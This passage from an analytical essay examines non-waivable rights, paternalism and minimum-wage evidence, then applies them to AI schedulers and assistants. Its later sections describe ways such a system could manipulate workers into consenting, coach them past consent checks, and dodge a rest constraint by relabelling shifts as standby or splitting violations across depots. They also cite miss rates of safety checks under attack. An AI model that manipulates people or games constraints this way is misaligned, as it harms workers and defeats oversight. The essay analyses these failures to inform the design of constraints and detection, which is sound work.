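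His smallest example has three people, each of whom can sign a contract or refuse it. The contract could be for a job that exposes the worker to a serious health hazard. Basu makes three assumptions:

- Each person prefers to sign, whatever the others do.
- No single signature makes any difference to the other two people, as far as they can tell.
- Everyone prefers the outcome in which nobody signs to the one in which all three sign.

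Suppose nobody has signed, and then the three sign one after another:

| Change | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 signs | Better | Same | Same |
| Person 2 signs too | Same | Better | Same |
| Person 3 signs too | Same | Same | Better |
| From nobody signing to everybody signing | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Every step makes one person better off and nobody worse off, so by the Pareto principle no step should be stopped. But the three steps together leave everyone worse off than at the start. A government that must either ban or allow the contract should therefore ban it. If it granted an exception whenever one more signature seemed harmless, all three people would end up signing.

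Basu's game requires that indifference not be transitive, so that a person can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but not between A and C. With ordinary preferences, the table would be contradictory. Person 1 is better off after her own signature and indifferent to each of the next two, so she would be as well off at the end as after her own signature, and therefore better off than at the start.

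Basu defends this with the example of sugar in coffee. Most people can't taste the difference between one grain of sugar and two, or between any number of grains and one more, but they can taste the difference between one grain and several hundred. He still assumes that clear preferences are transitive, so a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The coffee example does not quite fit a game with only three people. Suppose each person notices changes in her welfare larger than a fixed amount t, but not smaller ones. She prefers to sign, so signing must be worth more than t to her. The other two signatures each reduce her welfare by at most t, so by at most 2t together. Her net loss when all three sign is less than t, which she would not notice, so she would not prefer that nobody signed. Basu's three people therefore need more unusual preferences than a coffee drinker's.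 With four or more people, a fixed limit on what they notice is enough, and the example becomes more natural as the number grows.

Suppose each of the firm's 1,000 workers gains $5 a week by signing, and each signature lowers everyone else's pay by one cent a week, which is too little for anyone to notice. If all of them sign, each worker gains $5 from her own signature but loses $9.99 through the other 999, so she is $4.99 a week worse off than if nobody had signed.

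### Yellow-dog contracts

Until the 1930s, many American employers hired only workers who signed contracts giving up their right to join a union. Workers called these yellow-dog contracts, and the Norris–La Guardia Act of 1932 made them unenforceable in federal courts. Basu offers his argument as a possible reason for that law. One worker who signs to get a job she wants may harm nobody, but if the contracts are legal, many firms will offer them, and jobs without the clause may get worse.

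Suppose jobs pay $20 an hour and workers are free to join a union. One firm offers $21 to anyone who gives up that freedom, and some workers accept. No single signature noticeably weakens the unions, but after thousands, the unions can no longer defend the old wage. Jobs that allow membership now pay $18, and those that forbid it pay $19. Each worker still earns a dollar more by signing than by refusing, but nearly all of them earn less than they did before anyone signed.

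This argument mainly protects people who did not want to sign. These are workers strongly averse to a health hazard, or to giving up union membership, who find that the jobs they would have chosen have become worse or disappeared. Basu is explicit that a worker who knowingly accepts the hazard for extra pay is not a victim on whose behalf a court should act.

Basu does not claim to have shown that this happened in the United States. He says that would require building a realistic model of the labour market and checking whether the effect occurs. Some employers in export-processing zones, which poorer countries set up to attract foreign firms, now require workers to give up collective bargaining. If the effect does not occur there, Basu would allow the contracts, because a ban would hurt the workers it was meant to help.

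An economist could also reject the premise that one signature affects nobody. In the 1,000-worker example, each signature costs the other 999 workers a cent each, or $9.99 in all. That is a real cost even if no individual feels it, and the usual remedy is to charge the signer for it. With a charge of $9.99 a week, a worker who gains only $5 from signing would refuse, but one who gains $15 could still sign, whereas a ban would stop both.

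Basu partly supports this view. He suggests that people may have finer "subliminal" preferences beneath the ones they are aware of, and that relying on these removes the paradox. He acknowledges that a government doing so would overrule the preferences people express. Much of the argument still holds under the reply, since unrestricted signing is harmful on both accounts. The reply is an objection only to the ban, and a charge is practical only if someone can estimate the harm and collect the money.

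Basu also describes a simpler way a ban can change what people want. When hourly wages are low, workers may need very long hours to get by. If a law limits everyone's hours, employers have less labour available and may have to pay more per hour, and workers may then no longer want the long hours. The British business ministry found that few people working long hours would accept less pay for a 48-hour week, but its survey can't show what they would choose if everyone's hours fell and hourly wages rose. Whether wages would rise enough is an empirical question, and in some industries they might not.

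### One system and millions of people

All three arguments predate modern AI systems, and some of their premises apply better than others to a single system that deals with millions of people.

Schelling's argument becomes stronger when applied to a large AI system, because size makes a refusal to concede more credible. He observes that a negotiator with many similar deals can say, "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." A scheduler that handles a million workers can take this position with each of them. A worker with one employer cannot, because giving in tonight does not weaken her position in other negotiations. A non-waivable right gives her the kind of fixed position that the system already has. The argument still assumes that the system responds to the value of a waiver, which an optimizer does almost by definition.

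The premise in the argument about evidence, that most waivers are bad, does not follow from the number of waivers a system collects. A system that uses honest methods a million times collects a million honest waivers. But the share of bad waivers now depends on one system's methods instead of averaging out over thousands of landlords, some decent and some not. Experiments show that AI systems can become manipulative, and if this one does, its methods affect everybody at once. The harm and the benefit both grow with the number of people, so the comparison between them stays the same.

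The premise that bad waivers are hard to prove is only partly true here. Because one system keeps a single log, an inspector could pick 1,000 of the people who agreed at random and have independent advisers interview them. If 300 had misunderstood or felt pressured, a regulator could use a measured value of about 0.3 for f, the share of waivers that are bad, in the formula. This would not identify the bad waivers among the other 999,000, and lawmakers would still have to decide whether to disregard all the waivers.

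To keep the mathematics simple, Basu adds a "person 0" to his model, who is always ready to trade with everyone and whose own welfare never changes. An AI system can be just as available, but its score improves with every waiver, so it has an incentive to encourage them. It may also control what happens to people who refuse. If it gives them worse shifts, signing can become each person's best choice. The premise that everyone prefers to sign would then be true because of the system's own actions.

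The premise that a single signature makes no noticeable difference is more likely to hold among millions of people than among three. Suppose workers let the scheduler study how they respond to its requests. One worker's record adds almost nothing to its predictions, but a million records may let it predict when a worker will give in, even one who refused to share her record.

The premise that everyone would prefer a world in which nobody signs does not carry over automatically, and it needs separate support for each right. It is plausible for records that teach a system how to pressure people, and for waivers of rest that lead firms to expect short nights from everyone, but not for a million patients who each agree to a knee operation, because their agreement does not make refusing any worse for the next patient.

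## The objection that non-waivable rights are paternalistic

A worker's agreement may make no difference even when she knows exactly what she wants. Suppose she finishes at 23:00, sleeps well on six hours, and is saving for a deposit on a flat. She values a full night's rest at only $30, so she would gladly take the 6:00 shift for a $100 bonus. The firm would gladly pay it because an agency worker costs $150 more. A scheduler with a consent-blind constraint still excludes her from the shift.

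She can complain that the rule overrides her choice on a matter that mostly concerns her own sleep, and that it treats her as unfit to decide. It also costs her $70, the difference between the bonus and what the rest is worth to her. Philosophers call a rule paternalistic if it restricts people for their own good, as a parent restricts a child.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this objection most fully, in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's view that even a rash person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg thought competent adults were sovereign over choices that affect only themselves. According to *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), he regarded this sovereignty as all or nothing, so the state may not interfere even slightly to prevent great harm. He also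 feared that if the state treated adults as children, they would become like children, because people who never decide for themselves lose the ability to do so.

Arneson rejects the claim that paternalism is always wrong. A seat-belt law and a government that dictates how everyone must worship both restrict people for their own good, but the seat-belt law hardly affects a person's control over her life. He thinks the state may impose a slight restriction if it prevents an enormous loss. This answers the general objection to paternalism, but it gives little support to the rest rule, because the harm from one short night, like the restriction, is usually small.

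How much the rule takes from the worker also depends on what autonomy is. Davidov finds three accounts in the philosophical literature, and thinks each has some weight:

- On Feinberg's account, autonomy is the freedom to make one's own choices, so the rule plainly infringes it.
- On another, it is the ability to live by one's deeper goals. The worker's goal is the flat, and she can still save for it, though more slowly.
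- On the third, the wrong lies in the insult. Davidov thinks a general law gives people less reason to feel insulted than a decision about them personally.

The third account oddly implies that the worker could well find a consent-checked scheduler more insulting than a consent-blind one. If the consent-checked scheduler took her consent seriously, it might have to decide whether she was too tired or too short of money for her yes to count, whereas the consent-blind one treats everyone alike and makes no judgment about her.

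### Soft and hard paternalism

Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism, which overrides voluntary choices for the chooser's own good, from soft paternalism, which blocks only choices that are not voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates soft paternalism with John Stuart Mill's example of someone who is about to walk across a damaged bridge and cannot be warned of the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back only until it was clear that he knew about the damage and wanted to cross. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Feinberg's similar conclusion that the state may stop self-harm when it is substantially nonvoluntary, or interfere temporarily to find out whether it is.

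Voluntariness comes in degrees. In Arneson's summary, Feinberg thought a choice was less than fully voluntary if it resulted from coercion, a factual mistake, faulty reasoning, haste or emotions that prevent clear thinking. A choice only has to be "voluntary enough", and the standard rises with the size and permanence of the possible harm. A single tap might therefore be enough for a worker to accept one short night, but not a month of short nights that the worker could not cancel.

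Much of the case for non-waivable rights is not hard paternalism. Hudson classifies the argument about evidence as soft paternalism, because it applies only to waivers that people did not freely give. Schelling's argument doesn't assume that people choose badly, since even a worker who chooses perfectly can gain from being unable to give in. Basu's argument concerns harm that people do to one another by signing. Mill defended limits on working hours on similar grounds, writing that such laws could "give effect to" workers' own judgment of their interests (quoted in Spector 2006, *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*). Each worker might want shorter hours for everyone but be unable to get them by refusing alone.

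These replies work better for workers who benefit from the rule than for the worker saving for a flat. If she could prove that her choice was free, soft paternalism would give no reason to stop her. A rule that stopped her anyway to protect her colleagues would not be paternalistic toward her, but she would still lose $70 for their sake and could reasonably ask why. If the rule stopped her because she would be better off resting, the charge of hard paternalism would be correct.

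A ban that relied on the worker's later regret about the short night would still be hard paternalism, because Feinberg's test concerns the quality of her choice when she makes it. Arneson gives the example of young people who start smoking for the sake of style, knowing that older smokers usually wish they hadn't. By Feinberg's test, predicting that a worker will change her mind does not entitle the scheduler to disregard what she wants now.

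### Mill's limit

Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Yet in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that a contract by which someone sells himself as a slave should not be enforced. He reasoned that society normally lets people dispose of their own lives out of respect for their liberty, and that this contract would give up all of a person's liberty in one act. In the passage Hudson quotes, Mill says the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

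Feinberg could accept Mill's limit on agreeing to slavery, but not Mill's reason for it. He thought a reasonable person might agree to slavery, for instance in return for a million dollars paid in advance to someone he loved. His own objection was that testing whether such agreements were voluntary would be too cumbersome and expensive, so his limit, unlike Mill's, would not survive a perfect test of consent. Feinberg mostly thought that a person today has authority over the whole of her future, whereas Mill thought that the value of freedom limits how much of that future she can sign away.

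Mill's reasoning extends beyond slavery, but not as far as the minimum wage. Barnett (1986), in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights*, quotes Mill's remark that people should perhaps have some freedom to retract any agreement except one about "money or money's worth". This would let a worker cancel a promise to accept short nights throughout December, but it gives no reason to stop her from agreeing to one tonight. A contract to work for $8 an hour falls under Mill's exception because it is about money. For data, the remark supports preserving people's power to withdraw permission, as California and the GDPR do, but not banning them from giving it.

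### Davidov's reasons for overriding a willing worker

Davidov allows that some workers may waive a right without being under pressure. One of his examples is a workaholic with no family, friends or hobbies, who would rather have extra pay than a holiday. He argues that the law may sometimes override even her choice, and he accepts that some of his reasons are paternalistic.

Davidov begins by extending Mill's point about slavery. If the law may protect a person's future freedom from her present choices, it might also stop her from agreeing that her employer can dismiss her arbitrarily, because she would then depend on the employer's goodwill for as long as she kept the job. He would apply the same argument to dignity. As he says himself, this is a matter of degree, and one short night is far from servitude. Accepting less than the minimum wage may leave a worker with fewer options later,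 but having no job may do so too.

Another reason is that people often lack the information to judge what they are giving up. To judge a waiver of pension rights, a worker would have to compare complicated financial products and estimate how long she will live. Davidov imagines a firm that offers someone 50% more pay to give up her legal status as an employee. He would still refuse to honour the waiver, partly because she could hardly work out the value of every right that depends on that status. Feinberg would probably call this soft paternalism. The same reasoning applies well to data, since few people can foresee what a company will infer from their records. It does little to justify the rest rule, because anyone can understand a seven-hour night, although the effect of many such nights on a person's health is harder to judge.

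Even when people have the facts, they also make predictable mistakes, such as underestimating risks, giving too much weight to the present and trusting their own judgment too much. Davidov cites research by Pauline Kim in which American workers still believed that the law protected them from arbitrary dismissal, even after seeing information to the contrary. But everyone has such biases, including lawmakers and the people who design schedulers. If bias were enough to make a choice involuntary, hardly any choice would be voluntary. Bias therefore justifies making a right non-waivable only if there is evidence that people badly misjudge that particular kind of waiver and that rule-makers judge it better.

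Davidov's last paternalistic reason is that people might approve of the restriction if they thought about it calmly. Spector discusses Gerald Dworkin's version of this idea, in which people who know their own weaknesses would agree to a kind of insurance against decisions that are "far-reaching, potentially dangerous, and irreversible". Dworkin's model is Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. Unlike Odysseus, however, the worker never asked to be restrained. Spector also objects that a contract has two parties, and the one who gains from it would not have agreed to let a court cancel it. He would instead ask which general rules people would choose before they knew which side of a bargain they would be on. In either version, the idea is a better reason to stop people from agreeing to slavery or permanent disclosures of sensitive data than to stop them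 from agreeing to a single shift.

Reasons for non-waivability that concern other people are less open to the charge of paternalism. If some workers accept less than the legal minimum, their colleagues come under pressure to do the same. A worker who agrees to put up with discrimination also makes discrimination harder for society to end. Davidov does not think the interests of a worker's family are enough to justify non-waivability, because the worker is not a means to their ends and the law cannot force her to spend her evenings with them. The argument from pressure on colleagues applies to wages and hours, and to data when one person's records help a firm predict how others will behave.

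In cases of doubt, Davidov would presume that the worker needed her rights, for much the same reason Kronman gives in his argument about evidence. The presumption is easier to defend where the loss of autonomy is small. Davidov considers the loss small for the worker offered 50% more pay, because she remains free to become a real contractor and only can't do an employee's job while labelled a contractor.

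His conclusion about the 48-hour week is more moderate. He calls the loss of autonomy far from trivial and the paternalistic reasons for the limit not very strong, so he would let workers waive part of it under certain conditions.

### Declining to take part

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin replies to the objection differently. She defends courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, even when both parties agreed freely. She defines paternalism, in a passage Spector quotes, as substituting one's own judgment for another person's, on matters within that person's control, because one thinks one's own is better. An omission can be paternalistic as well as an action. But a court may instead refuse because it does not want to help one person exploit another.

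Her simplest example is a man who refuses to buy cigarettes for a smoker. His refusal is paternalistic if his motive is to make the smoker quit. But if he just does not want to contribute to the smoker's addiction, he is making a decision about his own conduct, and the smoker can still buy cigarettes without his help.

Spector objects that a bargain both people freely accept is not normally unfair, because consent removes the wrong. He adds that even if some unfairness remains, the exploited person's consent may free a third party from responsibility for helping. The first objection seems too hasty. If a man dying of thirst knowingly promised everything he owned for a bottle of water, many people would still call the price exploitative. Spector might answer that such desperate need makes the promise less than voluntary, but that would partly commit him to treating many employment contracts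 as defective too.

Spector's other point is a stronger objection to Shiffrin's argument in minimum-wage cases. Her argument covers a court that declines to enforce a contract, but not one that rewrites its terms. In these cases, the court orders the employer to pay more than the worker agreed to accept. The worker has usually sued for this, so the court is overruling her earlier decision, not her present one. But when the government sued the Alamo foundation, its associates still wanted to work without wages, so the result can't be described as merely declining to enforce an agreement. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, thinks it correct to call laws that cap interest rates paternalistic. They prevent people from taking loans they want at higher rates, and a minimum wage has a similar effect on someone who wants a job at $8.

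In data law, the reply fits California's refusal to enforce a person's promise never to opt out, because the court does not have to do anything to that person. It fits the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work less well, because the state fines firms that use such systems even if every worker agrees.

### Control over oneself

Barnett has an argument against slavery contracts that does not rely on protecting anyone from a bad choice. He argues that a person cannot transfer control over herself, so the contract has nothing to transfer. Hudson sets out the argument roughly as follows:

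1. X agrees to obey every command that Y gives.
2. Y orders X to punch Z, who has done nothing wrong.
3. If the contract binds X, she violates Y's right by refusing and Z's right by obeying.
4. A consistent set of rights cannot contain both claims, and X's promise to Y cannot cancel Z's right not to be punched.
5. So Y has no right to X's complete obedience, and X keeps the right to control herself.

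One might object that X never had a right to punch Z, so the example shows nothing about which rights she can transfer. Barnett replies that X did have a right to control her own body, that she needs this control to respect Z's rights, and that the example shows she cannot give the right up. But X could promise to obey only lawful commands, which would avoid the conflict and still be very close to slavery.

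Barnett therefore also argues that people cannot in fact transfer control of their bodies. If X sells her car, the buyer can control it just as she did, but if she sells herself, her body still moves only when she decides to move it. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik pointed out that drugs, brainwashing or brain surgery might remove her control. Barnett concedes that his argument does not cover such cases, although he would not enforce a promise to undergo a procedure that made her dependent on someone else.

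The argument allows ordinary waivers. Hudson says that a person may let others benefit from her control over herself, provided that she can always withdraw. A singer who backs out of a concert may have to pay damages, but a court should not make her sing. Similarly, the scheduled worker could agree to the 6:00 shift and change her mind at midnight, perhaps losing her bonus. Barnett's argument therefore supports inalienable rights that people can waive on a single occasion, but not a constraint on short nights that applies regardless of consent.

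Barnett's argument gives even less support to non-waivable rights over wages and data. Barnett treats money as something people can freely transfer, so a worker can give up part of her pay. A record of her location is separate from her body, and a company can control a copy as fully as she can. An argument that enough data would let a company control her behaviour would be about a particular use of the data.

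Barnett adds that a universal ban on certain transfers is not paternalistic, because it denies everyone the same option and nobody acts as anyone else's parent. The same reasoning would imply that a ban on smoking is not paternalistic, since it would also apply to everyone, including the legislators who voted for it. Yet the purpose of that ban could still be to protect smokers from themselves.

### Who pays for the protection

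A separate complaint is that a non-waivable right can harm the person it protects. Suppose the minimum wage is $10 an hour, and a new worker's labour is worth $9 an hour to the only employer near her home. She would accept $9, but the employer won't hire her at $10, so she has no job even though her right to the minimum wage is intact. She could make this complaint even if the rule were not paternalistic.

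Some employers have enough power over wages to hold them down, and a legal minimum can lead them to hire more people. This is the reply to the standard economic argument that there are fewer jobs whenever the law raises the price of labour. Suppose a firm can hire ten people at $10 an hour but must pay $11 to attract an eleventh, and has to pay everyone the same. The eleventh costs it $21 an hour, $11 for her and a dollar more for each of the others. If her work brings in $15, the firm won't hire her. With a legal minimum of $11, the firm has to pay the first ten that much anyway, so she costs only $11 and it hires her. If the minimum were above $15, the firm still wouldn't hire her.

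*The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer, 2019) examined 138 increases in American state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. It compared the number of jobs that disappeared below each new minimum with the number that appeared at or just above it, using states without an increase as controls. Over the following five years, affected workers' hourly pay rose by about 6.8%. Their employment rose by about 2.8%, but the margin of error includes a fall of almost 3%. The average also hides some signs of job losses in industries that compete with producers elsewhere.

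Jardim, Long, Plotnick and colleagues (2022) found a less favourable result in Seattle. *Minimum-Wage Increases and Low-Wage Employment* compares the city with other parts of Washington State after Seattle raised its minimum wage to as much as $13 in 2016. A 2017 version of the study estimated that hourly pay in low-wage jobs rose by about 3% while hours fell by about 9%. In the published version, the researchers acknowledge that part of the fall in hours came from jobs whose pay had risen above the study's cut-off, so they no longer counted as low-wage. When the researchers followed individual workers, they found no change in the workers' chances of staying employed but a fall in their hours, especially for those with little experience.

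Economists also disagree about California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, which took effect in April 2024. In *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) found that fast-food employment in the state fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country in the year to September 2024. Their median estimate, after further adjustments, was a loss of 18,000 jobs. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy of UC Berkeley studied the same increase and found no loss. The answer depends on what would have happened to these restaurants without the law, which nobody can observe.

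Reviews of many studies narrow the disagreement somewhat. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2022) found that about 79% of American studies reported that minimum wages had a negative effect on employment. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) found a median elasticity of −0.13 across 72 published studies, meaning that when a minimum wage raises affected workers' pay by 10%, their employment falls by about 1.3%. Both findings can be right, since most of the effects could be negative but small.

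If 1,000 people earn $10 an hour and the minimum wage rises to $11, an elasticity of −0.13 implies that 13 of them lose their jobs. The other 987 gain a total of $987 an hour, and the 13 lose a total of $130 an hour until they find other work. The group earns much more in total, but some of the 13 might have chosen to keep working for $10. So the evidence suggests that the harm from a moderate minimum wage is usually small compared with its benefits, but it doesn't show that everyone the minimum wage protects is better off.

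These figures do not carry over directly to other non-waivable rights. A firm cannot offset the cost of a minimum wage by cutting its lowest-paid workers' wages, but it can offset the cost of a right to rest that way if those workers earn more than the minimum. Suppose the right costs the firm $6 a week per worker, and wages fall by the same amount. Someone who values her rest at $10 gains $4, while the workaholic who places no value on it loses $6. People can value such rights highly. Davidov cites an Israeli survey in which employees valued strong job security at 20% of their salary on average, and notes that individuals may value it at much more or less.

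If people cannot waive their data rights, a company may raise its price or stop offering a service. The dying patient in Hudson's example would go without the experimental drug.

### Limiting a system and limiting a person

A constraint on an AI system removes one way of doing something, but does not by itself forbid anyone from doing it. If the scheduler cannot assign short nights, the worker saving for a flat may still be able to work them by phoning her manager or swapping shifts with a colleague, unless the law forbids them too. A patient whose AI assistant will not publish her medical history can post it herself.

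Feinberg's own view allows for such differences. According to Arneson, Feinberg rejected hard paternalism in the criminal law but would let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, because punishment and official condemnation are much more coercive than a tax. A limit on a machine is usually less coercive still, since a person who gets around it faces no penalty.

Shiffrin's reply also fits this case better than it fits the minimum wage. A company that declines to build a tool for collecting waivers is much like the person who won't buy the cigarettes. It can truthfully say that it does not want its product to wear people down, without claiming to know better than they do how much sleep they need. A law requiring every company to build the same limit into its products would need a further justification, because it would also bind companies that do not share that concern.

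The size of the intrusion can be put in simple terms. Let b be what the exchange is worth to the person, and t what it would cost her to arrange it without the system. She will use the other route if it costs less than b, so the constraint costs her whichever of the two is smaller:

min(b, t)

For the worker saving for a flat, b is $70. If phoning her manager takes $2 worth of time and trouble, the constraint costs her $2. If only the scheduler can change the roster, t is effectively unlimited, and she loses the full $70, as she would under a legal ban.

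As people come to rely on AI systems, t tends to rise. A new manager may not know how to override the software, and workers may forget how to arrange cover among themselves. If every scheduling product has the same limit, changing employers won't help either. A constraint that was a minor inconvenience when the firm installed the system could become a real restriction on people's lives, even though nobody has changed its wording.

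The objection from paternalism has nearly its full force when a user depends on the assistant to act. Suppose a man who cannot use his hands relies on an AI assistant for his letters, banking and official forms. He wants to send his medical records to a journalist, but the assistant has a privacy constraint that his consent cannot lift. Another user could quickly send the file herself, but he would have to ask a relative or carer, which would reveal to them what he wanted only the journalist to know.

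However, dependence also makes a person's consent easier to obtain, as with the workers who relied on the scheduling app for car-sharing and wage advances. The constraint therefore burdens a dependent person more than it burdens other people, but he may also need the protection more.

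## Ignoring consent and checking it compared, with numbers

A constraint that ignores consent blocks short nights that workers would have been glad to work. Checking consent allows those nights, but also allows some waivers that the system talked workers into. Which design leaves workers better off depends on how many waivers of each kind there are, how much is at stake in each, and how accurately the check distinguishes them.

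Suppose that in one month 50 of the firm's 1,000 workers really want to waive their rest for a night and would each be $40 better off if they did. The app's requests induce another 350 workers to agree, and each ends up $100 worse off. The scheduler may use only waivers that pass a check, which accepts 90% of genuine waivers and 20% of induced ones. These numbers are invented and cover only the workers' welfare.

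| Waivers | Number | Accepted | Effect on each worker | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | 50 | 45 | +$40 | +$1,800 |
| Induced | 350 | 70 | −$100 | −$7,000 |
| All | 400 | 115 | | −$5,200 |

Checking consent leaves the workers $5,200 worse off in total. Ignoring consent leaves them with no gain or loss, because everyone keeps her rest, but the 50 willing workers miss out on $2,000.

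The check rejects four out of five induced waivers. But there are seven times as many induced waivers as genuine ones, so 61% of the 115 waivers it accepts are still induced.

Counting the firm's savings would reverse the result. If each accepted waiver saves the firm $150, the 115 waivers save it $17,250, more than three times what the workers lose. But a rights constraint is meant to rule out that kind of trade. The firm could pay an extra $100 to everyone who waives, which would leave no worker worse off and still save the firm $5,750, but rewording the message is cheaper.

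The result depends on the harm being large. If an induced waiver cost the worker only $20, checking would yield +$400, and the two designs yield the same when the harm is about $26. The example also treats every induced waiver as harmful, although some people agree because of a bonus that makes them better off. If 100 of the 350 had accepted such a bonus and gained $20 each, and the check accepted a fifth of their waivers too, checking would still yield −$2,800.

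### How accurate the check has to be

Let G be the number of genuine waivers, g what each is worth to the worker, I the number of induced waivers, and h the harm each one does. The check accepts a share α of genuine waivers and a share β of induced ones. Checking consent then yields

αGg − βIh

and it beats ignoring consent when

β < αGg / (Ih)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1,800 / 35,000, or about 5.1%. The check would have to reject about 95% of induced waivers while still accepting 90% of genuine ones. The limit changes with the number of waivers the system can induce:

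| Induced waivers | Result when the check accepts 20% of them | Highest acceptance rate at which checking breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | +$1,600 | No limit |
| 90 | $0 | 20% |
| 350 | −$5,200 | 5.1% |
| 900 | −$16,200 | 2% |

A more persuasive system needs a more accurate check because persuasion increases only I. The 50 workers who wanted a short night would have waived their rest anyway, so their $1,800 stays the same however persuasive the app's messages become. Each doubling of I halves the maximum share of induced waivers that the check can accept.

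Coaching may also raise β. If the scheduler induced 900 waivers and coached workers well enough for 30% of them to pass, checking would cost the workers $25,200.

With only ten induced waivers, checking is clearly better, yielding +$800 even if the check accepted all ten. Software that gains nothing from a yes, such as a calendar that asks before sharing an appointment, is probably closer to this case. But if the annoyance of being asked costs each of the 1,000 workers as little as $2, the +$1,600 becomes −$400.

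No published test measures how well a check can detect induced consent, but there are figures for an easier task. In the experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic found that its automated check blocked 89% of them and missed 11%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked the check with artificial examples of bad behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 11% and 7% miss rates are both above 5.1%, and they come from the company that sells the product. A consent check would probably do worse, because the danger of a command is usually visible in its text or its target, whereas a worker who has given in after a fourth message may tap the same button as one who is glad of the shift.

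Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied what happens when people can choose between being asked about an action and ruling it out. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that she was travelling. Thirty-five participants began by setting an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

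The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, along with 11 actions that the tasks required. Under the "ask" rules, participants approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Before the simulated day began, they had said the assistant should never take 56 of the 199, but they approved 24 of those 56 when it asked.

Some approvals were surely sensible. All 31 people whom the assistant asked let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would find helpful. Without that action, the approval rate is still 61%. If participants had approved the 31 blocked actions at the overall rate of 67%, about 21 would have gone ahead. The "never" rules would then have prevented 21 unrequested actions but also blocked up to 11 useful ones. This is worthwhile if an unrequested action does more than about half as much harm as a useful one does good.

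The people who chose "never" may have been more cautious to begin with, in which case they would have approved fewer than 21. The participants also had no real money or data at stake, which may have made them quicker to agree. On the other hand, the prompts described each action neutrally, which an app that profits from approval would not do.

### Removing the reason to ask

The comparison so far treats the 350 induced waivers as fixed. But if consent cannot lift the constraint, the system gains nothing by inducing waivers. A better check makes each request less likely to succeed, but the system still gains the full $150 from each one that does.

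*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a general condition for this. It represents a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. D is the system's decision, U is the score it optimizes, and X is anything else in the diagram, such as a user's opinions. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over X if its best policy would use D to influence X as a means to a higher score. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U.

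For a consent-checked scheduler, the chain is

request → consent → permitted rosters → staffing cost

A consent-blind constraint deletes the arrow from consent to permitted rosters. If no other chain connects consent to cost, the scheduler has no incentive to influence consent, whatever the numbers are. If a chain does exist, the incentive depends on the numbers, since a waiver that saves $1 may not be worth a message that costs $2. The theorem covers a single decision, so applying it to a scheduler that works every night also requires checking for chains through later nights.

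One such chain can run through detection. Suppose the scheduler sometimes assigns a short night despite the constraint, perhaps because of faulty records, and the firm finds out mainly when workers complain. A worker who agreed to the shift is less likely to complain. Let d be the chance that the firm catches the violation, and suppose a caught violation costs the scheduler $300 in its score, while one that goes unnoticed saves $150. The expected value of assigning the short night is

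(1 − d) × 150 − d × 300

This is −$255 if d is 0.9 for a worker who never agreed, and +$15 if d falls to 0.3 for a worker who did. The scheduler then has a reason to collect consents even though they have no official effect. The remedy is to detect short nights without relying on the worker, for instance by comparing the times she enters and leaves the depot.

Training can also reward solicitation directly. The firm may have bought the app's language model from a company that trained it on conversations in which a yes counted as success. Or it may have trained the scheduler while it could still use waivers and added the constraint afterward. In either case, the system could keep sending the messages because it learned to, even though they no longer save money. The firm would have to retrain it without rewarding agreement. The problem would be easy to detect by counting requests for waivers,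 since a scheduler that cannot use them has no legitimate reason to ask.

It also matters where the constraint is applied. A firm could train the scheduler on cost alone and then install a separate filter that blocks short nights. Bajgar and Horenovsky warn against this because the training would push the scheduler toward violations the filter misses. They would include the penalty for violations in the score from the start, so that avoiding them is part of the task. Violations would still have to be detected, since the score can only include those that somebody finds.

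### Getting the act counted as something else

Ignoring consent removes one way for the scheduler to get a 6:00 start, but that start would still save $150. If the scheduler can get it another way, it has the same incentive to do so.

For example, it could record the 6:00 start as "standby", which requires the worker to wait at the depot without officially being on shift. The constraint applies to shifts, so this complies with its wording. Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss this as the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. When a constraint blocks the best plan, a capable system may find the closest plan that satisfies the constraint's wording but defeats its purpose.

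The scheduler could also split a violation into parts that are each permissible. Suppose the firm runs separate schedulers at two depots. The first gives a worker a shift that ends at 23:00, and the second gives her one that starts at 6:00 the next morning. She has only seven hours between shifts, but neither roster shows this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that the information needed to judge an AI agent's action may not be in the action itself. A constraint on rest therefore has to apply to the worker's combined shifts from every system that can call her in.

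Forbidden acts are hard to recognize even when nobody disguises them. Yan also tested software that sorts an assistant's tools into categories by reading their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden categories and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it classified ten deliberately difficult tools a second time, it gave five of them different action labels. Yan did not test misleading descriptions, which would presumably get more tools through.

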